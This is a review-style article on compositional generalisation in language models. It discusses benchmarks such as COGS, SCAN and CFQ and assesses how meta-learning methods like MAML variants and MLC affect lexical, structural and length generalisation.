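# Meta-learning, structured architectures and data augmentation as routes to out-of-distribution robustness in language models

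## What counts as a new structure, and how is a model tested on one?

Meta-learning, structured architectures and data augmentation are three methods for making neural language models more reliable on sentences that differ from their training data. Researchers usually test a model on examples set aside at random from the same collection as its training data. These examples come from the same distribution, so they contain the same words and constructions at about the same frequencies. Out-of-distribution generalisation is correct behaviour on inputs from a different distribution. Its most studied form in language is compositional generalisation, which means handling new combinations of parts that each occurred in training. For example, a person who understands "John loves Mary" also understands "Mary loves John" on first hearing it.

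A model can be nearly perfect on held-out examples and still fail on new combinations, because the training data often fit more than one rule. Suppose that in every training sentence where a prepositional phrase modifies a noun, that noun is the object of the verb, as in "Noah ate the cake on the plate". A learner could conclude that any noun phrase can take a prepositional phrase, or that only objects can. Both rules give the right answer on every held-out sentence from the same source, so distinguishing them requires a sentence like "The cake on the plate burned", where the modified noun is the subject. Which rule the learner adopts depends on its inductive bias, meaning its preference for some generalisations over others that fit the training data equally well. Kim and Linzen (2020), in *COGS*, describe this pair of rules and note that children learn the general one, although they probably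 never hear modifiers in every possible position. Their dataset tests models on combinations that are similarly missing from the training data.

### Words, structures, depth and length

COGS is a semantic parsing task. The model reads an English sentence and writes its logical form, a formal expression of the sentence's meaning. Any sequence-to-sequence model, which maps an input string to an output string, can attempt it. Kim and Linzen generated all the sentences from a small grammar of English, so they know exactly which combinations the training set lacks. One of the training pairs looks like this:

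```
A hedgehog ate the cake.
*cake(x4); hedgehog(x1) AND eat.agent(x2, x1) AND eat.theme(x2, x4)
```

Each x stands for a thing or an event, and its number is the position of the corresponding word, counting from zero. So x2 is an eating event whose agent (the eater) is x1, a hedgehog, and whose theme (the thing eaten) is x4, the cake. The asterisk marks a definite description, here "the cake", which goes at the front, before the semicolon.

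Lexical generalisation means using a known word in a position or construction where it did not occur in training. In COGS, for example, "hedgehog" occurs only as a subject in the training set but is an object in the test set, as in "The baby liked the hedgehog". Many other nouns occur as objects in training, so the structure of that sentence is familiar and the model only has to put "hedgehog" in their place. *Compositional Generalization Requires Compositional Parsers* (Weißenhorn et al., 2022) describes this as learning to fill fixed templates.

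Structural generalisation means handling a phrase structure in a new position, or nested more deeply than in training, regardless of the words in it. "The cake on the plate burned" puts a structure in a new position. No training sentence has a modified subject, so no template from the training set fits this sentence. In the correct logical form, the cake burned, although "plate" is the noun next to the verb. *SLOG* (Li, Donatelli and colleagues, 2023) found that Transformers, the architecture behind today's large language models, often pick the nearer noun in such sentences. For "A cat on the mat froze", they produce a logical form in which the mat froze.

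The other kind of new structure is deeper nesting. "Ava saw the ball in the bottle on the table" contains two nested prepositional phrases, and adding "on the floor" makes three. In the COGS training set, prepositional phrases and clauses inside clauses ("Emma said that Noah knew that...") are nested at most two deep. The test sentences are nested three to twelve deep.

Deeply nested sentences are also long, so a test of depth may also test length generalisation, which means correct behaviour on inputs or outputs longer than any in training, whatever their structure. This happens in COGS, where the longest output in training has 153 tokens (the units in which the model writes) and the longest correct output in the test set has 480. Kim and Linzen found that 90.3 per cent of the errors on the depth cases were outputs that ended too early, which either depth or length could explain. Li and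 colleagues later separated the two. They trained models on depths up to two and on depth four, tested them on depth three and on depths five to twelve, and sorted the deeper test sentences by whether the correct output was longer than anything in training. When it was longer, every Transformer scored zero, including T5 and LLaMA, two models with extensive pretraining on ordinary text. When it was not, accuracy was only 29 to 46 per cent on nested prepositional phrases and still zero on centre-embedded clauses ("the cat that the horse that the dog liked chased"), so depth is difficult even when the output is no longer than those in training.

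### The first COGS results

COGS has 21 categories of new combination, with 1,000 test sentences each. Eighteen are lexical, and the three structural ones are the modified subject and the two kinds of deeper nesting. Kim and Linzen trained three small models without pretraining. One was a Transformer with 9.5 million parameters, and the others were LSTMs, an older design that processes a sentence word by word, with 10 and 11 million. The models scored 96 to 99 per cent on 3,000 held-out sentences of the familiar kind. On the new combinations, the Transformer averaged 35 per cent, the LSTM that processes sentences in one direction 32, and the LSTM that processes them in both directions 16. Scores across runs that differed only in their random starting point had a standard deviation of six to eight points.

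The results behind these averages are sharply divided. The training set contains one example of "hedgehog". In a second experiment, Kim and Linzen included 100 examples of each test word. The table gives accuracy in per cent, first with one example and then with 100.

| New in the test sentence | Transformer | LSTM, both directions | LSTM, one direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Hedgehog" as object | 31, then 86 | 5, then 93 | 18, then 91 |
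| Prepositional phrase on the subject | 0, then 0 | 0, then 0 | 0, then 0 |
| More deeply nested clauses | 0, then 0 | 0, then 0 | 0, then 0 |
| More deeply nested prepositional phrases | 0, then 0 | 0, then 1 | 2, then 2 |

More examples of a word fix most of the lexical failure but leave the structural failure unchanged. This is partly expected because the extra sentences contain no modified subjects or deeper nesting, but it shows that the two kinds of failure respond to different things. A larger Transformer did not help either. With 45 million parameters the average fell to 20 per cent, although results varied so much between runs that the drop means little.

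Some lexical generalisation was also hard. With one training example of each word, the Transformer scored 87 per cent on "cockroach", which is an object in training and a subject in testing. It scored only 17 per cent on "shark" as a subject and 6 per cent as an object. "Shark" appears in training only as an isolated word.

All of these figures use exact match, which counts an output as correct only if it matches the whole target. The measure is strict in ways that have little to do with meaning. When a verb known only from active sentences appeared in the passive, the one-directional LSTM scored 48 per cent, yet only 7 of its 2,591 errors had the wrong structure. Often it had written a different verb. Exact match also rejects outputs that are logically equivalent to the target but list the conjuncts in another order or number the variables differently. Li and colleagues therefore sort the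 conjuncts and renumber the variables before comparing. Under this more lenient scoring, a Transformer without pretraining still got none of the sentences with a prepositional phrase on the subject right, and T5 got fewer than one in a hundred right. The notation therefore does not fully explain the failure, though it may explain part of it, since the models had to learn the original notation during training. Wu and colleagues (2023) argue in *ReCOGS* that incidental details of the COGS format affect scores so strongly that its validity as a test of meaning is in question.

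### SCAN and its splits

The first results of this kind came from SCAN, a simpler task that Lake and Baroni (2017) introduced in *Generalization without Systematicity*. The model translates commands into sequences of actions. "Jump twice" becomes JUMP JUMP, and "jump around right" becomes a right turn and a jump, repeated four times. SCAN has 13 input words, 6 actions and 20,910 possible commands. Researchers reuse the same commands and change only the split, the division into training and test sets.

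Lake and Baroni tried 180 configurations of recurrent networks, the family that includes LSTMs, all without pretraining. When they trained on a random 80 per cent of the commands, the best network got 99.8 per cent of the rest right. Their favoured network got about 93 per cent right even when trained on only 4 per cent of the commands. But a random test set is less novel than it looks. Even when they trained on 2 per cent of the commands, every test command without an "and" or "after" had occurred in training, usually as part of a longer command.

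In the length split, training covers commands that need up to 22 actions, and the test set covers those that need 24 to 48. The best network scored 20.8 per cent. When Lake and Baroni prevented the network from ending an answer before it reached the correct length, accuracy rose to 60.2 per cent, so stopping too early accounted for about half of the errors.

The add-jump split is the best known. In training, "jump" appears only as a one-word command, while "walk", "run" and "look" appear in every combination. At test time the network must carry out "jump twice", "jump opposite left" and so on. The best network scored 1.2 per cent. In COGS terms this is lexical generalisation, because "jump", like "shark", appears in training only in isolation.

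Lake and Baroni ran the same experiment with "turn left" as the isolated command, and the best network scored 90.3 per cent. It did better than with "jump" because the training outputs for many other commands, such as "walk left", also included a left turn, whereas the JUMP action occurred only with the bare command. A learner that had extracted the rule for "twice" would have treated both commands alike. Adding composed commands with "jump" to the training set gradually raised accuracy, to 38 per cent with 8 of them and 88 per cent with 32.

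Networks of that generation can do better than the near-zero score on "jump". *Jump to better conclusions* (Bastings et al., 2018) repeated the experiments, using validation sets to decide when to stop training, and found that well-tuned models with attention (a mechanism that lets the output draw on particular input words) generalised to some degree. *Rearranging the Familiar* (Loula et al., 2018) tested new combinations of familiar words instead of a word seen only in isolation. Its splits, which later work calls template splits, withhold combinations such as "jump around right" from training, while "jump", "around" and "right" all occur there in other combinations. The networks did better on these splits than on add-jump, but the overall conclusion was still that they do not generalise systematically.

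### Measuring how new a combination is

In the splits described so far, someone chose what to withhold. Keysers, Schärli and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring Compositional Generalization*, replaced that choice with a measurement. They call the basic elements of an example its atoms, and the ways atoms combine its compounds. They consider a test good if atoms are about equally common in the training and test data, so that rare words cannot explain a failure, and compounds differ as much as possible between the two.

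Both divergences have the same form:

```
divergence = 1 − Σ p^α · q^(1−α)
```

Here p is the share of an atom or compound in the training data, q is its share in the test data, and the sum runs over all atoms or all compounds. The result ranges from 0 (identical distributions) to 1 (nothing in common). α is 0.5 for atoms and 0.1 for compounds.

The verbs "direct" and "produce" can each fill the question frames "Who ... Inception?" and "Did Christopher Nolan ... Goldfinger?", which gives four questions. In this example, the training data is split equally between "Who directed Inception?" and "Did Christopher Nolan produce Goldfinger?", and the test data is split equally between the other two. Each verb and each frame is equally common in both sets, so the atom divergence is 0. No combination of verb and frame appears in both sets, so the compound divergence is 1.

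Now suppose all four questions appear in both sets. In the training data the first two make up 45 per cent each and the other two 5 per cent each, and in the test data the proportions are reversed. The atom divergence is still 0. For the compounds the sum is 2 × (0.45^0.1 × 0.05^0.9) + 2 × (0.05^0.1 × 0.45^0.9), or about 0.85, and the divergence falls to 0.15. With α at 0.5 it would have been 0.40. Keysers and colleagues chose a low α because they thought it mattered more whether a compound occurs in training at all than how often it does.

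In real datasets, the atoms are the rules that generated each example. The compounds are pieces of the graph that records how those rules were applied, weighted to avoid counting overlapping pieces twice. A maximum compound divergence (MCD) split maximizes compound divergence while keeping atom divergence at or below 0.02. On SCAN, the MCD splits reach a compound divergence of about 0.74, compared with 0.44 for the length split and 0.05 for a random split.

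The same researchers built a larger dataset for the purpose, Compositional Freebase Questions (CFQ). It holds 239,357 English questions, mostly about films and the people who make them, each paired with a SPARQL query that retrieves the answer from Freebase, a public database of facts. One of the simpler questions asks which costume designer of E.T. married the cinematographer of Mannequin. The model has to write the query for each question. Keysers and colleagues trained an LSTM with attention and two kinds of Transformer on CFQ, and accuracy fell steadily as compound divergence rose.

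CFQ and COGS define novelty differently. In COGS, the withheld combinations never occur in training, and a linguist can name each one. CFQ's MCD splits guarantee a large overall difference between training and test data, but Kim and Linzen point out that this difference may not correspond to any principled linguistic distinction. Moisio, Creutz and Kurimo (2026), in *Type Diversity Enables Transformers to Generalise Compositionally*, question whether compound divergence explains the difficulty of such splits at all.

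### More structure, and sentences that people wrote

Because 18 of the 21 categories in COGS are lexical, a good average score is weak evidence of structural generalization. Yao and Koller (2022), in *Structural generalization is hard for sequence-to-sequence models*, fine-tuned T5 on COGS, and it scored 83 per cent overall but only 3 per cent on the structural categories. Li and colleagues built SLOG to fill this gap. Its 17 categories are all structural, with three taken from COGS and 14 new. The new ones include relative clauses on subjects ("The cat that froze smiled"), questions about an indirect object ("Who did Noah give the cake to?") and questions that reach into an embedded clause ("What did Emma say that the cat found?").

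The SLOG training set extends the COGS training set from 24,155 examples to 32,755. It adds relative clauses and simple questions, because a model cannot recombine pieces that were absent from its training data. It also adds 200 free-standing noun phrases with modifiers, such as "the cat on the table" with no verb, which matter for testing modified subjects. In COGS a modifier never occurs near the start of a sentence, so a model may fail on "The cake on the plate burned" because of the unfamiliar position numbers and not because of the structure. The free-standing phrases rule out that explanation, though researchers still dispute whether it is fair to test a structure in a position where it never appeared in training. Scores on SLOG depend heavily on the type of system. T5 scores 40.6 per cent, while *On the Role of Directionality in Structural Generalization* (Wei, 2026) reports 90.7 per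 cent for a parser with built-in grammar rules.

SCAN, COGS, SLOG and CFQ are all artificial, so researchers check results against two collections of human-written questions, GeoQuery and Spider. GeoQuery pairs questions about United States geography with database queries. Keysers and colleagues report that it has only 877 questions and 98 query patterns, against 34,921 patterns in CFQ. To test for new combinations, researchers can divide it so that the query patterns in the test part do not occur in training. Spider is larger and covers many databases. It pairs questions with queries in SQL, the standard database language, and its usual split tests a model on databases absent from training. Human-written questions vary more in phrasing than sentences generated from a grammar, which makes these datasets more realistic but the results harder to interpret. Nobody has a complete list of the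 rules behind the questions, so an error on a new combination may equally be due to an unusual word or an unfamiliar database.

### Three places to intervene

Lake and Baroni closed their paper with two suggestions that later became research programmes, meta-learning and structured architectures. Meta-learning changes the training procedure. It trains the model on many small learning problems, called episodes, each with a few study examples and some queries to answer from them. The aim is to make the model better at learning new rules in general. A structured architecture changes the model's design to restrict or guide how parts combine, for example through a grammar or operations on trees, so that a modified noun phrase can go wherever a plain one can. Data augmentation changes only the data, adding artificial training examples made mostly by recombining pieces of existing ones. Lake and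 Baroni did something similar by hand when they added composed commands with "jump" to the training set.

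## How does meta-learning train a model to generalise, and what has it achieved?

Several rules can fit the same training data, and ordinary training does not particularly favour one that also holds beyond that data. It also does not penalise a model for memorising long stretches of its training sentences. Conklin, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Meta-Learning to Compositionally Generalize*, therefore find it unsurprising that models trained this way fail on new combinations.

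In meta-learning, the model learns from some examples, and training then penalises its errors on different ones, so a strategy that only fits the first set does badly. According to *From Frege to chatGPT* (2024), this appeals to researchers because they can define the problems at which the model should excel and let optimisation find useful inductive biases, without having to write a grammar into the model.

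The difficulty then lies in choosing the problems. Mitchell, Finn and Manning (2021), in *Challenges of Acquiring Compositional Inductive Biases via Meta-Learning*, frame this as building a family of problems that will instil a given inductive bias. Even a well-chosen family may not be enough. *Meta-Learning of Structured Task Distributions in Humans and Machines* (2020) argues that meta-learners have inductive biases of their own, and that they may learn the statistical patterns produced by the problems' underlying rules instead of the rules themselves. If so, the choice of architecture still matters.

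### Testing each update on similar sentences

Conklin and colleagues leave the task as it is and change how training updates the weights. Their method is a variant of model-agnostic meta-learning (MAML), a general technique built around trial updates. Each training step starts with a batch of examples drawn at random. For each of them, the procedure draws a similar example from the same training set, which gives a second batch. The model takes a trial update on the first batch, and the procedure measures the loss (the error that training tries to reduce) of the updated model on the second. It then discards the trial weights and makes the real update to the original ones:

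```
trial update:  θ′ = θ − α ∇L₁(θ)
objective:     L₁(θ) + L₂(θ′)
```

Here θ stands for the model's weights, L₁ and L₂ are the losses on the first and second batch, and α is the size of the trial step. Ordinary training on the same two batches would minimise L₁(θ) + L₂(θ), so the only change is that the second loss comes after the trial update. For a small α, a standard approximation makes the effect visible:

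```
L₂(θ′) ≈ L₂(θ) − α ∇L₁(θ) · ∇L₂(θ)
```

The product of the two gradients is large when a change that helps on the first batch would also help on the second. Minimising the objective therefore favours weights at which learning from one sentence carries over to similar sentences.

The choice of similarity measure determines what the model must carry over from one example to another. Conklin and colleagues tried three measures. Edit distance counts the word changes needed to turn one sentence into another. A string kernel counts the word sequences that two sentences share. A tree kernel treats the sentences' logical forms as trees and counts the connected pieces they share. For "The girl changed a sandwich beside the table", the first two measures select sentences of the same shape, such as "The girl rolled a drink beside the table". The tree kernel selects "A sandwich changed", "The girl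 changed", "The block was changed by the girl" and the single word "change". Memorising "changed a sandwich beside the table" as one piece doesn't help a model with these examples. Half of the draws come from the thousand most similar examples and half from the whole training set.

Conklin and colleagues tested this with small models, without pretraining, on COGS and on the MCD splits of SCAN, which maximise compound divergence. They also ran a control that paired batches at random, to separate the effect of the trial update from that of similarity. The table gives average accuracy in per cent over ten runs. "Similar pairs" were chosen by edit distance on SCAN, whose outputs have no tree structure, and by the tree kernel on COGS.

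| Model and training | MCD1 | MCD2 | MCD3 | COGS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, ordinary | 27.4 | 31.0 | 9.6 | 34.5 |
| LSTM, random pairs | 44.8 | 31.9 | 10.0 | 36.4 |
| LSTM, similar pairs | 47.6 | 35.2 | 11.4 | 41.0 |
| Transformer, ordinary | 2.6 | 3.1 | 2.3 | 58.6 |
| Transformer, random pairs | 2.8 | 3.2 | 3.2 | 64.4 |
| Transformer, similar pairs | 4.7 | 6.7 | 6.5 | 66.7 |

The two largest gains came mostly from the trial update. Training with random pairs produced 17 of the 20 points that the LSTM gained on MCD1 and 6 of the 8 that the Transformer gained on COGS. Similarity mattered more for the LSTM on COGS. The LSTM's gain on MCD3 was smaller than the margin of error, and the Transformer remained below 7 per cent on every SCAN split. The method also combined well with data augmentation, raising the accuracy of an LSTM trained on augmented data from 51.5 to 58.9 per cent on MCD1.

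Other choices changed the COGS score more than meta-learning did. With ordinary training, this Transformer scored 58.6 per cent, against 35 for the one that Kim and Linzen trained. Conklin and colleagues attribute such gaps to settings such as model size and training length. One meta-learning variant also scored from 54 to 73 per cent depending on the random seed, which sets the initial weights and the order of the batches. The researchers chose α and the sharpness of the similarity measure using a small sample of the COGS generalisation set. They never trained on that sample and used fresh seeds for the final runs, but the tuning still used information about the target distribution.

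These averages also don't establish any structural generalisation, since a model could score 85.7 per cent on COGS from the lexical categories alone. The four categories in which Conklin and colleagues plot the tree-kernel method against ordinary training are all lexical. In one, the model sees "shark" only as an isolated word in training and is tested on it as a subject.

Conklin's doctoral thesis, *Information Structure in Mappings* (2025), presents the meta-learning objective as a way to limit memorisation without changing the model itself. A smaller model would also have less capacity to memorise, but changing a model's size affects its performance for other reasons, so the effect of limiting memorisation would be hard to isolate.

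### Learning a vocabulary from the input

The other approach gives the model study examples at test time as well as in training. Lake (2019), in *Compositional generalization through meta sequence-to-sequence learning*, added an external memory to an LSTM. For each study example, the memory holds one vector for the command and one for its actions. The network compares each word of the query with the stored commands and retrieves a mixture of the stored actions, weighted by how well the commands match. It generates its answer from these mixtures.

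For the add-jump split, Lake trained the network on 10,000 episodes and reshuffled the meanings of "jump", "run", "walk" and "look" in each, so "jump" might mean WALK in one episode and LOOK in the next. The network therefore has to work out these meanings from the study examples, while its weights can store the meaning of "twice", which stays the same. Of the 24 ways to assign the four verbs to four actions, Lake left the correct one out of training. At test time, with its weights fixed, the network received four study examples, each showing one verb alone with its true action. It got 99.95 per cent of the composed "jump" commands right, compared with 0.03 per cent for the same network without the memory, trained in the ordinary way.

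During training the network had already seen every SCAN command, including the test commands and those with "jump" in every position, but never with all the correct meanings at once. Lake also ran a stricter version with 20 extra verbs and 20 extra actions, in which "jump" never meant JUMP during training. Accuracy was still 98.71 per cent. An ordinary network trained with the same extra verbs, each with one fixed meaning, reached 12.26 per cent, so a larger vocabulary does not explain the result. However, the comparison does not show how much the episodes themselves contributed, because the ordinary network saw "jump" only in isolation, while the meta-trained one saw it in composed commands with other meanings.

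The same method scored 99.96 per cent on commands containing "around right", a combination that the ordinary network never saw in training and always got wrong. It did much worse at generalising to longer action sequences. Lake built episodes to practise this, with study examples of fewer than 12 actions and queries of 12 to 22. On the test commands, which need at least 24 actions, accuracy was 16.64 per cent, against 7.71 per cent for the ordinary network.

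Lake and Baroni (2023), in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, replaced the special memory with a standard Transformer of about 1.4 million parameters. They call the procedure meta-learning for compositionality (MLC). The study examples and the query form one long input, and the Transformer's attention does the looking up. In their main experiment, each of the 100,000 training episodes has its own randomly generated grammar, which the model never sees. Four invented words stand for coloured circles, and three others are functions that repeat or rearrange the circles. An episode could include these study examples:

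```
dax  → RED
wif  → GREEN
lug  → BLUE
dax fep          → RED RED RED
wif blicket dax  → GREEN RED GREEN
dax kiki lug     → BLUE RED
lug kiki wif fep → GREEN GREEN GREEN BLUE

query: wif blicket dax kiki lug
```

The first three lines give the colours. "Fep" gives the colour before it three times, "blicket" puts the second colour between two copies of the first, and "kiki" swaps what is on its left with what is on its right. The last study example shows that "fep" acts on "wif" before "kiki" swaps the two sides, because the three greens come before the blue. The query contains a combination that appears in no study example. Following the same order, "wif blicket dax" is worked out first and gives GREEN RED GREEN. "Kiki" then moves the output of "lug" to the front, so the answer is BLUE GREEN RED GREEN.

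The training procedure compares the model's answer with the correct one and adjusts the weights. Word meanings change between episodes, so "dax" may be a function in the next one and "kiki" a colour, and the only useful thing to learn is how to work out a grammar from examples. The training also includes the study examples as extra queries, which the model can answer by copying. This teaches it to use the examples. In Lake's earlier network, accuracy on the basic add-jump task fell to 5.43 per cent without these extra queries.

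Researchers disagree about how much learning takes place after training. *From Frege to chatGPT* describes a slow learning algorithm that changes the network's weights and a fast one that runs in its activations as it reads the examples. *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands* (2026) argues that MLC has only one level of learning and is much more limited than MAML, because the network never adapts its parameters to a new task. On either account, the model must handle a new grammar with the weights it learned in training, and later experiments tested how far this ability extends beyond the rules it practised.

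### The comparison with people

Lake and Baroni gave the same kind of problem to 30 people recruited online, and excluded five who failed attention checks. The remaining 25 worked through 14 study examples and answered 10 queries, with the study examples still on the screen. Their answers matched the grammar exactly in 80.7 per cent of cases, and in 72.5 per cent when the correct output was longer than any they had studied. About a quarter of the errors translated each word into a single circle, as if none of the words were functions.

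Lake and Baroni kept the grammar of this test out of MLC's training, including versions with the words and colours exchanged. When they sampled answers from the trained model, 82.4 per cent were correct overall, and 77.8 per cent were correct on the longer outputs. The model's overall score is close to people's partly because, in 20 per cent of training cases, Lake and Baroni replaced the correct answer with a human-like error to match the accuracy they had measured in people. The score shows that the model reproduced this mixture on an unfamiliar grammar, but it is not independent evidence that the model is as reliable as a person. The mix of errors also differed, with one-circle-per-word translations making up 56.3 per cent of the model's errors and 24.4 per cent of people's.

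Other results from the experiment depend less on that choice. When the model gave its most probable answer instead of a sampled one, the most systematic of ten training runs got every query right. A Transformer trained only on the 14 study examples, without meta-learning, got none right in any of its ten runs. Queries that were hard for people also tended to be hard for the model, with a correlation of 0.79 across only ten queries.

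Lake and Baroni also compared MLC with symbolic models, which apply explicit rules. They scored each model by the log-likelihood it assigned to the participants' individual answers, where numbers closer to zero are better. A symbolic model that always applied the correct grammar, apart from random lapses, scored −538.8. A version that also modelled typical human errors scored −357.2, about the same as MLC's −358.1. The symbolic model had an advantage because the researchers gave it the grammar, which MLC had to infer.

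In a second task, 29 people guessed the meanings of invented instructions without any examples. After training on some participants' responses, MLC predicted the other participants' responses much better than the symbolic model did (−693.1 against −1,008.5). The symbolic model contained only three tendencies the researchers identified in advance, whereas MLC could learn others from the responses. Lake and Baroni present MLC as a model of adult skill and say that children could not plausibly acquire that skill through such training.

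### New words in old structures

For SCAN and COGS, Lake and Baroni made episodes by permuting the meanings of words in each benchmark's training set, rather than by generating new grammars. In SCAN, one random permutation exchanges the words "jump", "run", "walk", "look", "left" and "right", and another exchanges the six actions. The pair "walk twice" and WALK WALK might become "jump twice" and RUN RUN. Words such as "twice" and "around" keep their meanings. In COGS, words are exchanged only within their class, so any of 406 common nouns can replace any other, and names and certain verbs are likewise exchanged among themselves. About 5 per cent of the episodes keep the original words. At test time, words have their normal meanings, which the model has to infer from study examples taken from the training set.

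The table shows accuracy in per cent, averaged over five runs and calculated from the error rates in the *Nature* paper. The models in both columns have the same Transformer architecture and were not pretrained.

| Test | Ordinary training | MLC |
|---|---|---|
| SCAN, familiar distribution | 100.00 | 99.98 |
| COGS, familiar distribution | 99.88 | 99.66 |
| SCAN, add jump | 0.73 | 99.78 |
| SCAN, around right | 48.87 | 99.96 |
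| SCAN, opposite right | 0.00 | 99.94 |
| COGS, 18 lexical categories | 93.92 | 99.13 |

Meta-learning produces very large gains on SCAN, and accuracy on familiar commands barely falls. The gain on COGS is modest because ordinary training already did well. Even if Lake and Baroni's ordinarily trained Transformer got every structural sentence wrong, it would average about 80 per cent over all 21 categories, compared with 66.7 per cent for the best meta-trained Transformer in the experiments by Conklin and colleagues. One difference is that Lake and Baroni went through the COGS training set 300 times, while the earlier experiments amounted to about 32 passes. Ordinary training with better settings therefore removes much of what first looked like a failure of lexical generalisation in COGS.

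Lake and Baroni describe these tests as covering new words and word combinations, "as opposed to new sentence structures". The paper's text, but not its table, reports that MLC got nothing right on SCAN's length split or on the three structural categories of COGS. This is understandable because the permutations, such as exchanging "hedgehog" for "cake", change a sentence's words but not its structure. If no training sentence has a modified subject, no permuted sentence has one either, and permutation likewise adds no deeper nesting or longer outputs.

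MLC's permutations also resemble data augmentation that swaps words. Both put a rare word into sentences where it never occurred, so the add-jump test no longer requires a kind of command the model has not practised. Augmentation normally gives a word one fixed meaning, whereas MLC changes the meaning every episode and makes the model infer it from the study examples. Conklin and colleagues object that augmentation makes the task easy enough to solve without compositional generalisation, and this applies to some extent to MLC as well. The permutations also rely on knowledge of the benchmark, since Lake and Baroni specified the word classes in advance and wrote an extra rule for swapping names with common nouns, which removes "the" or "a" where necessary.

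The Transformer alone does not explain the failure, since the model succeeded on longer outputs in the invented-word task, where episodes had varied grammars and often required new arrangements of functions. Lake and Baroni conclude that meta-learning works when a new episode resembles the training episodes as a whole, even if its queries differ from its study examples. It does not enable a standard network to handle episodes unlike those it trained on.

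A later system avoids the length failure by running a Transformer repeatedly, with each run performing one step of decomposition, guided by explicit schemas that the system stores and manages. Noviello, Beger and colleagues (2025), in *A Neuroscience-Inspired Dual-Process Model of Compositional Generalization*, trained this Transformer, which has 1.19 million parameters, on randomly generated grammars and report more than 99 per cent accuracy on all SCAN splits. Because the system combines meta-learning with a structured architecture, the result does not show what meta-learning would achieve alone.

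### Generating the study examples

Suitable study examples were easy to find in all these experiments, but they are harder to find when the right answer depends on a situation as well as a sentence. In gSCAN, an agent on a small grid receives an instruction such as "pull the small red square while spinning" and has to produce the exact sequence of actions. The same instruction requires different actions on a different grid, and the training set rarely contains a closely matching grid. On average, the nearest match differs in about 10 of its 36 cells.

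In *Generating Demonstrations for In-Context Compositional Generalization in Grounded Language Learning*, Spilsbury, Marttinen and Ilin (2023) generate the study examples. One model produces instructions related to the query by repeatedly masking about a fifth of its words and filling the gaps. A scoring step keeps the 16 that look most like instructions the training data would contain for the current grid. A second model, trained in the ordinary way, works out the actions for each instruction on that grid. A third reads these demonstrations together with the query and writes the answer. As in MLC, its training continually permutes the meanings of the action symbols. None of the models was pretrained.

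The main test withholds from training every instruction that combines "pull" with "while spinning", though each appears with other words. An ordinary Transformer succeeded in 22 per cent of cases. With generated demonstrations, the success rate rose to 80 per cent. Demonstrations retrieved from the training set gave 56 per cent with the better of two methods, and demonstrations chosen with full knowledge of the task gave 86 per cent. When Spilsbury and colleagues had a language model paraphrase the instructions in more natural English, generated demonstrations raised the success rate from 19 to 59 per cent.

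Two controls show that extra examples alone do not account for the gain. When the researchers used the same generated demonstrations as data augmentation, fine-tuning the ordinary Transformer on them, its success rate stayed at 22 per cent. When they kept the demonstrations in the input but stopped permuting the action symbols during training, success fell to 18 per cent. Success also depended on what the demonstrations contained. It was 21 per cent when none included the right verb and 30 per cent when none included the right adverb.

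The gain did not extend to every kind of novelty. On ReaSCAN, a related dataset with more complex instructions, success rose from 19 to 66 per cent on one split but fell from 67 to 28 per cent on another. Two other gSCAN splits remained almost unsolved. In one, the agent must walk to an object to its south-west, a direction absent from training, and it succeeded in 3 per cent of cases. In the other, it must move "cautiously" after seeing very few examples, and it never succeeded. Spilsbury and colleagues traced the difference to the action sequences. Pulling while spinning means turning left four times before each pull, and many training sequences for "push" have the same pattern once the symbols are swapped. Only 6 per cent of the training data match the south-west pattern in this way, and 0.0001 per cent match the cautious one.

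## Does meta-learning carry over to rules the model has not practised?

Lake and Baroni present MLC as an answer to an argument that the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn made in 1988. They argued that human abilities come in families, so that anyone who understands "John saw Mary" also understands "Mary saw John", and vice versa. This property is called systematicity. A symbolic system has it by design, because it represents the first sentence as a relation with two slots, saw(John, Mary), and whatever lets it build that representation also lets it build saw(Mary, John). A neural network can represent each sentence without representing the names and the verb as separate parts, so nothing in its design makes one ability come with the other. Fodor and Pylyshyn accepted that a network could behave systematically, but they asked why minds always do. *Fodor and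 Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, by Michael Goodale and Salvador Mascarenhas, illustrates the difference with a language of four sentences, aRa, aRb, bRa and bRb. A mind that stored them as a list would behave systematically, but the list would not explain why every speaker knows all four.

Lake and Baroni's evidence is behavioural. Goodale and Mascarenhas object that nothing in MLC guarantees systematic behaviour or explains it where it appears. They also tested whether MLC behaves systematically.

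### New queries for the same grammar

For these tests they took the most accurate version of MLC, a small Transformer that Lake and Baroni trained only on correct answers, without human-like errors. They kept the study examples from the original test and changed only the queries, generating 100 at random and running each under every assignment of words to colours. The model answered 51 of the queries correctly under every assignment, 24 under some assignments and 25 under none. The original test had only ten queries, so a perfect score on it was weak evidence about the rest of the grammar.

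One of the failures differs by one word from a query the model answered correctly. In the version below, "zup" is a colour word that appears only by itself in the study examples. As before, "fep" repeats a colour three times, "blicket" puts one colour between two copies of another, and "kiki" swaps the parts on either side of it.

```
zup → YELLOW

zup blicket zup kiki zup fep   (answered correctly)
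wif blicket zup kiki zup fep   (often answered wrongly)

correct answer to the second query:
YELLOW YELLOW YELLOW GREEN YELLOW GREEN
```

Goodale and Mascarenhas compare this to a person who understands "Ann introduced Bill to Claire" but not "Dan introduced Claire to Anne". The comparison is a little unfair, because the answer to the easier query is six yellow circles, which look the same in any order. Only the harder query tests whether the model orders the parts correctly.

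With the study examples in their original order, the model gave the intended answer to the harder query for 46 per cent of the assignments. Lake suggested shuffling the examples in case the failure was peculiar to that order, and this raised the figure to 64 per cent. Goodale and Mascarenhas also report figures that accept answers applying "blicket" last, which are 70 per cent before shuffling and 86 per cent after. The wording of the query allows that reading, although it is not the one the grammar specifies.

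Accuracy also depended on which colour the isolated word meant. In the original order, it was 62 per cent for green and 16 per cent for yellow. A learner that had extracted the rules would be equally accurate whatever the colour or the order of the examples. Unfamiliarity is a poor explanation for the effect of order, since Lake and Baroni shuffled the study examples in every training episode.

Woydt, Wüst and colleagues (2025), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy*, looked at other grammars. They re-ran the version of MLC that had learned to reproduce human-like errors on Lake and Baroni's 200 validation episodes, with ten attempts at each query. On the three worst episodes it got 41, 52 and 54 per cent right. These are extremes from a large set, and a model that has learned to make mistakes will make some, but the worst episode shows a definite failure of inference. Several of its study examples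 show a word that means "three times". Only one shows the word for "twice", and there the two words occur together:

```
colour + "three times" + "twice" → six circles
```

Since the first word accounts for three circles, the second must double them. The model instead tended to treat "twice" as another word for "three times". Woydt and colleagues attribute this error to MLC answering in a single pass, without checking a guessed rule against the study examples. They argue that models need to be able to check their guesses repeatedly and correct them.

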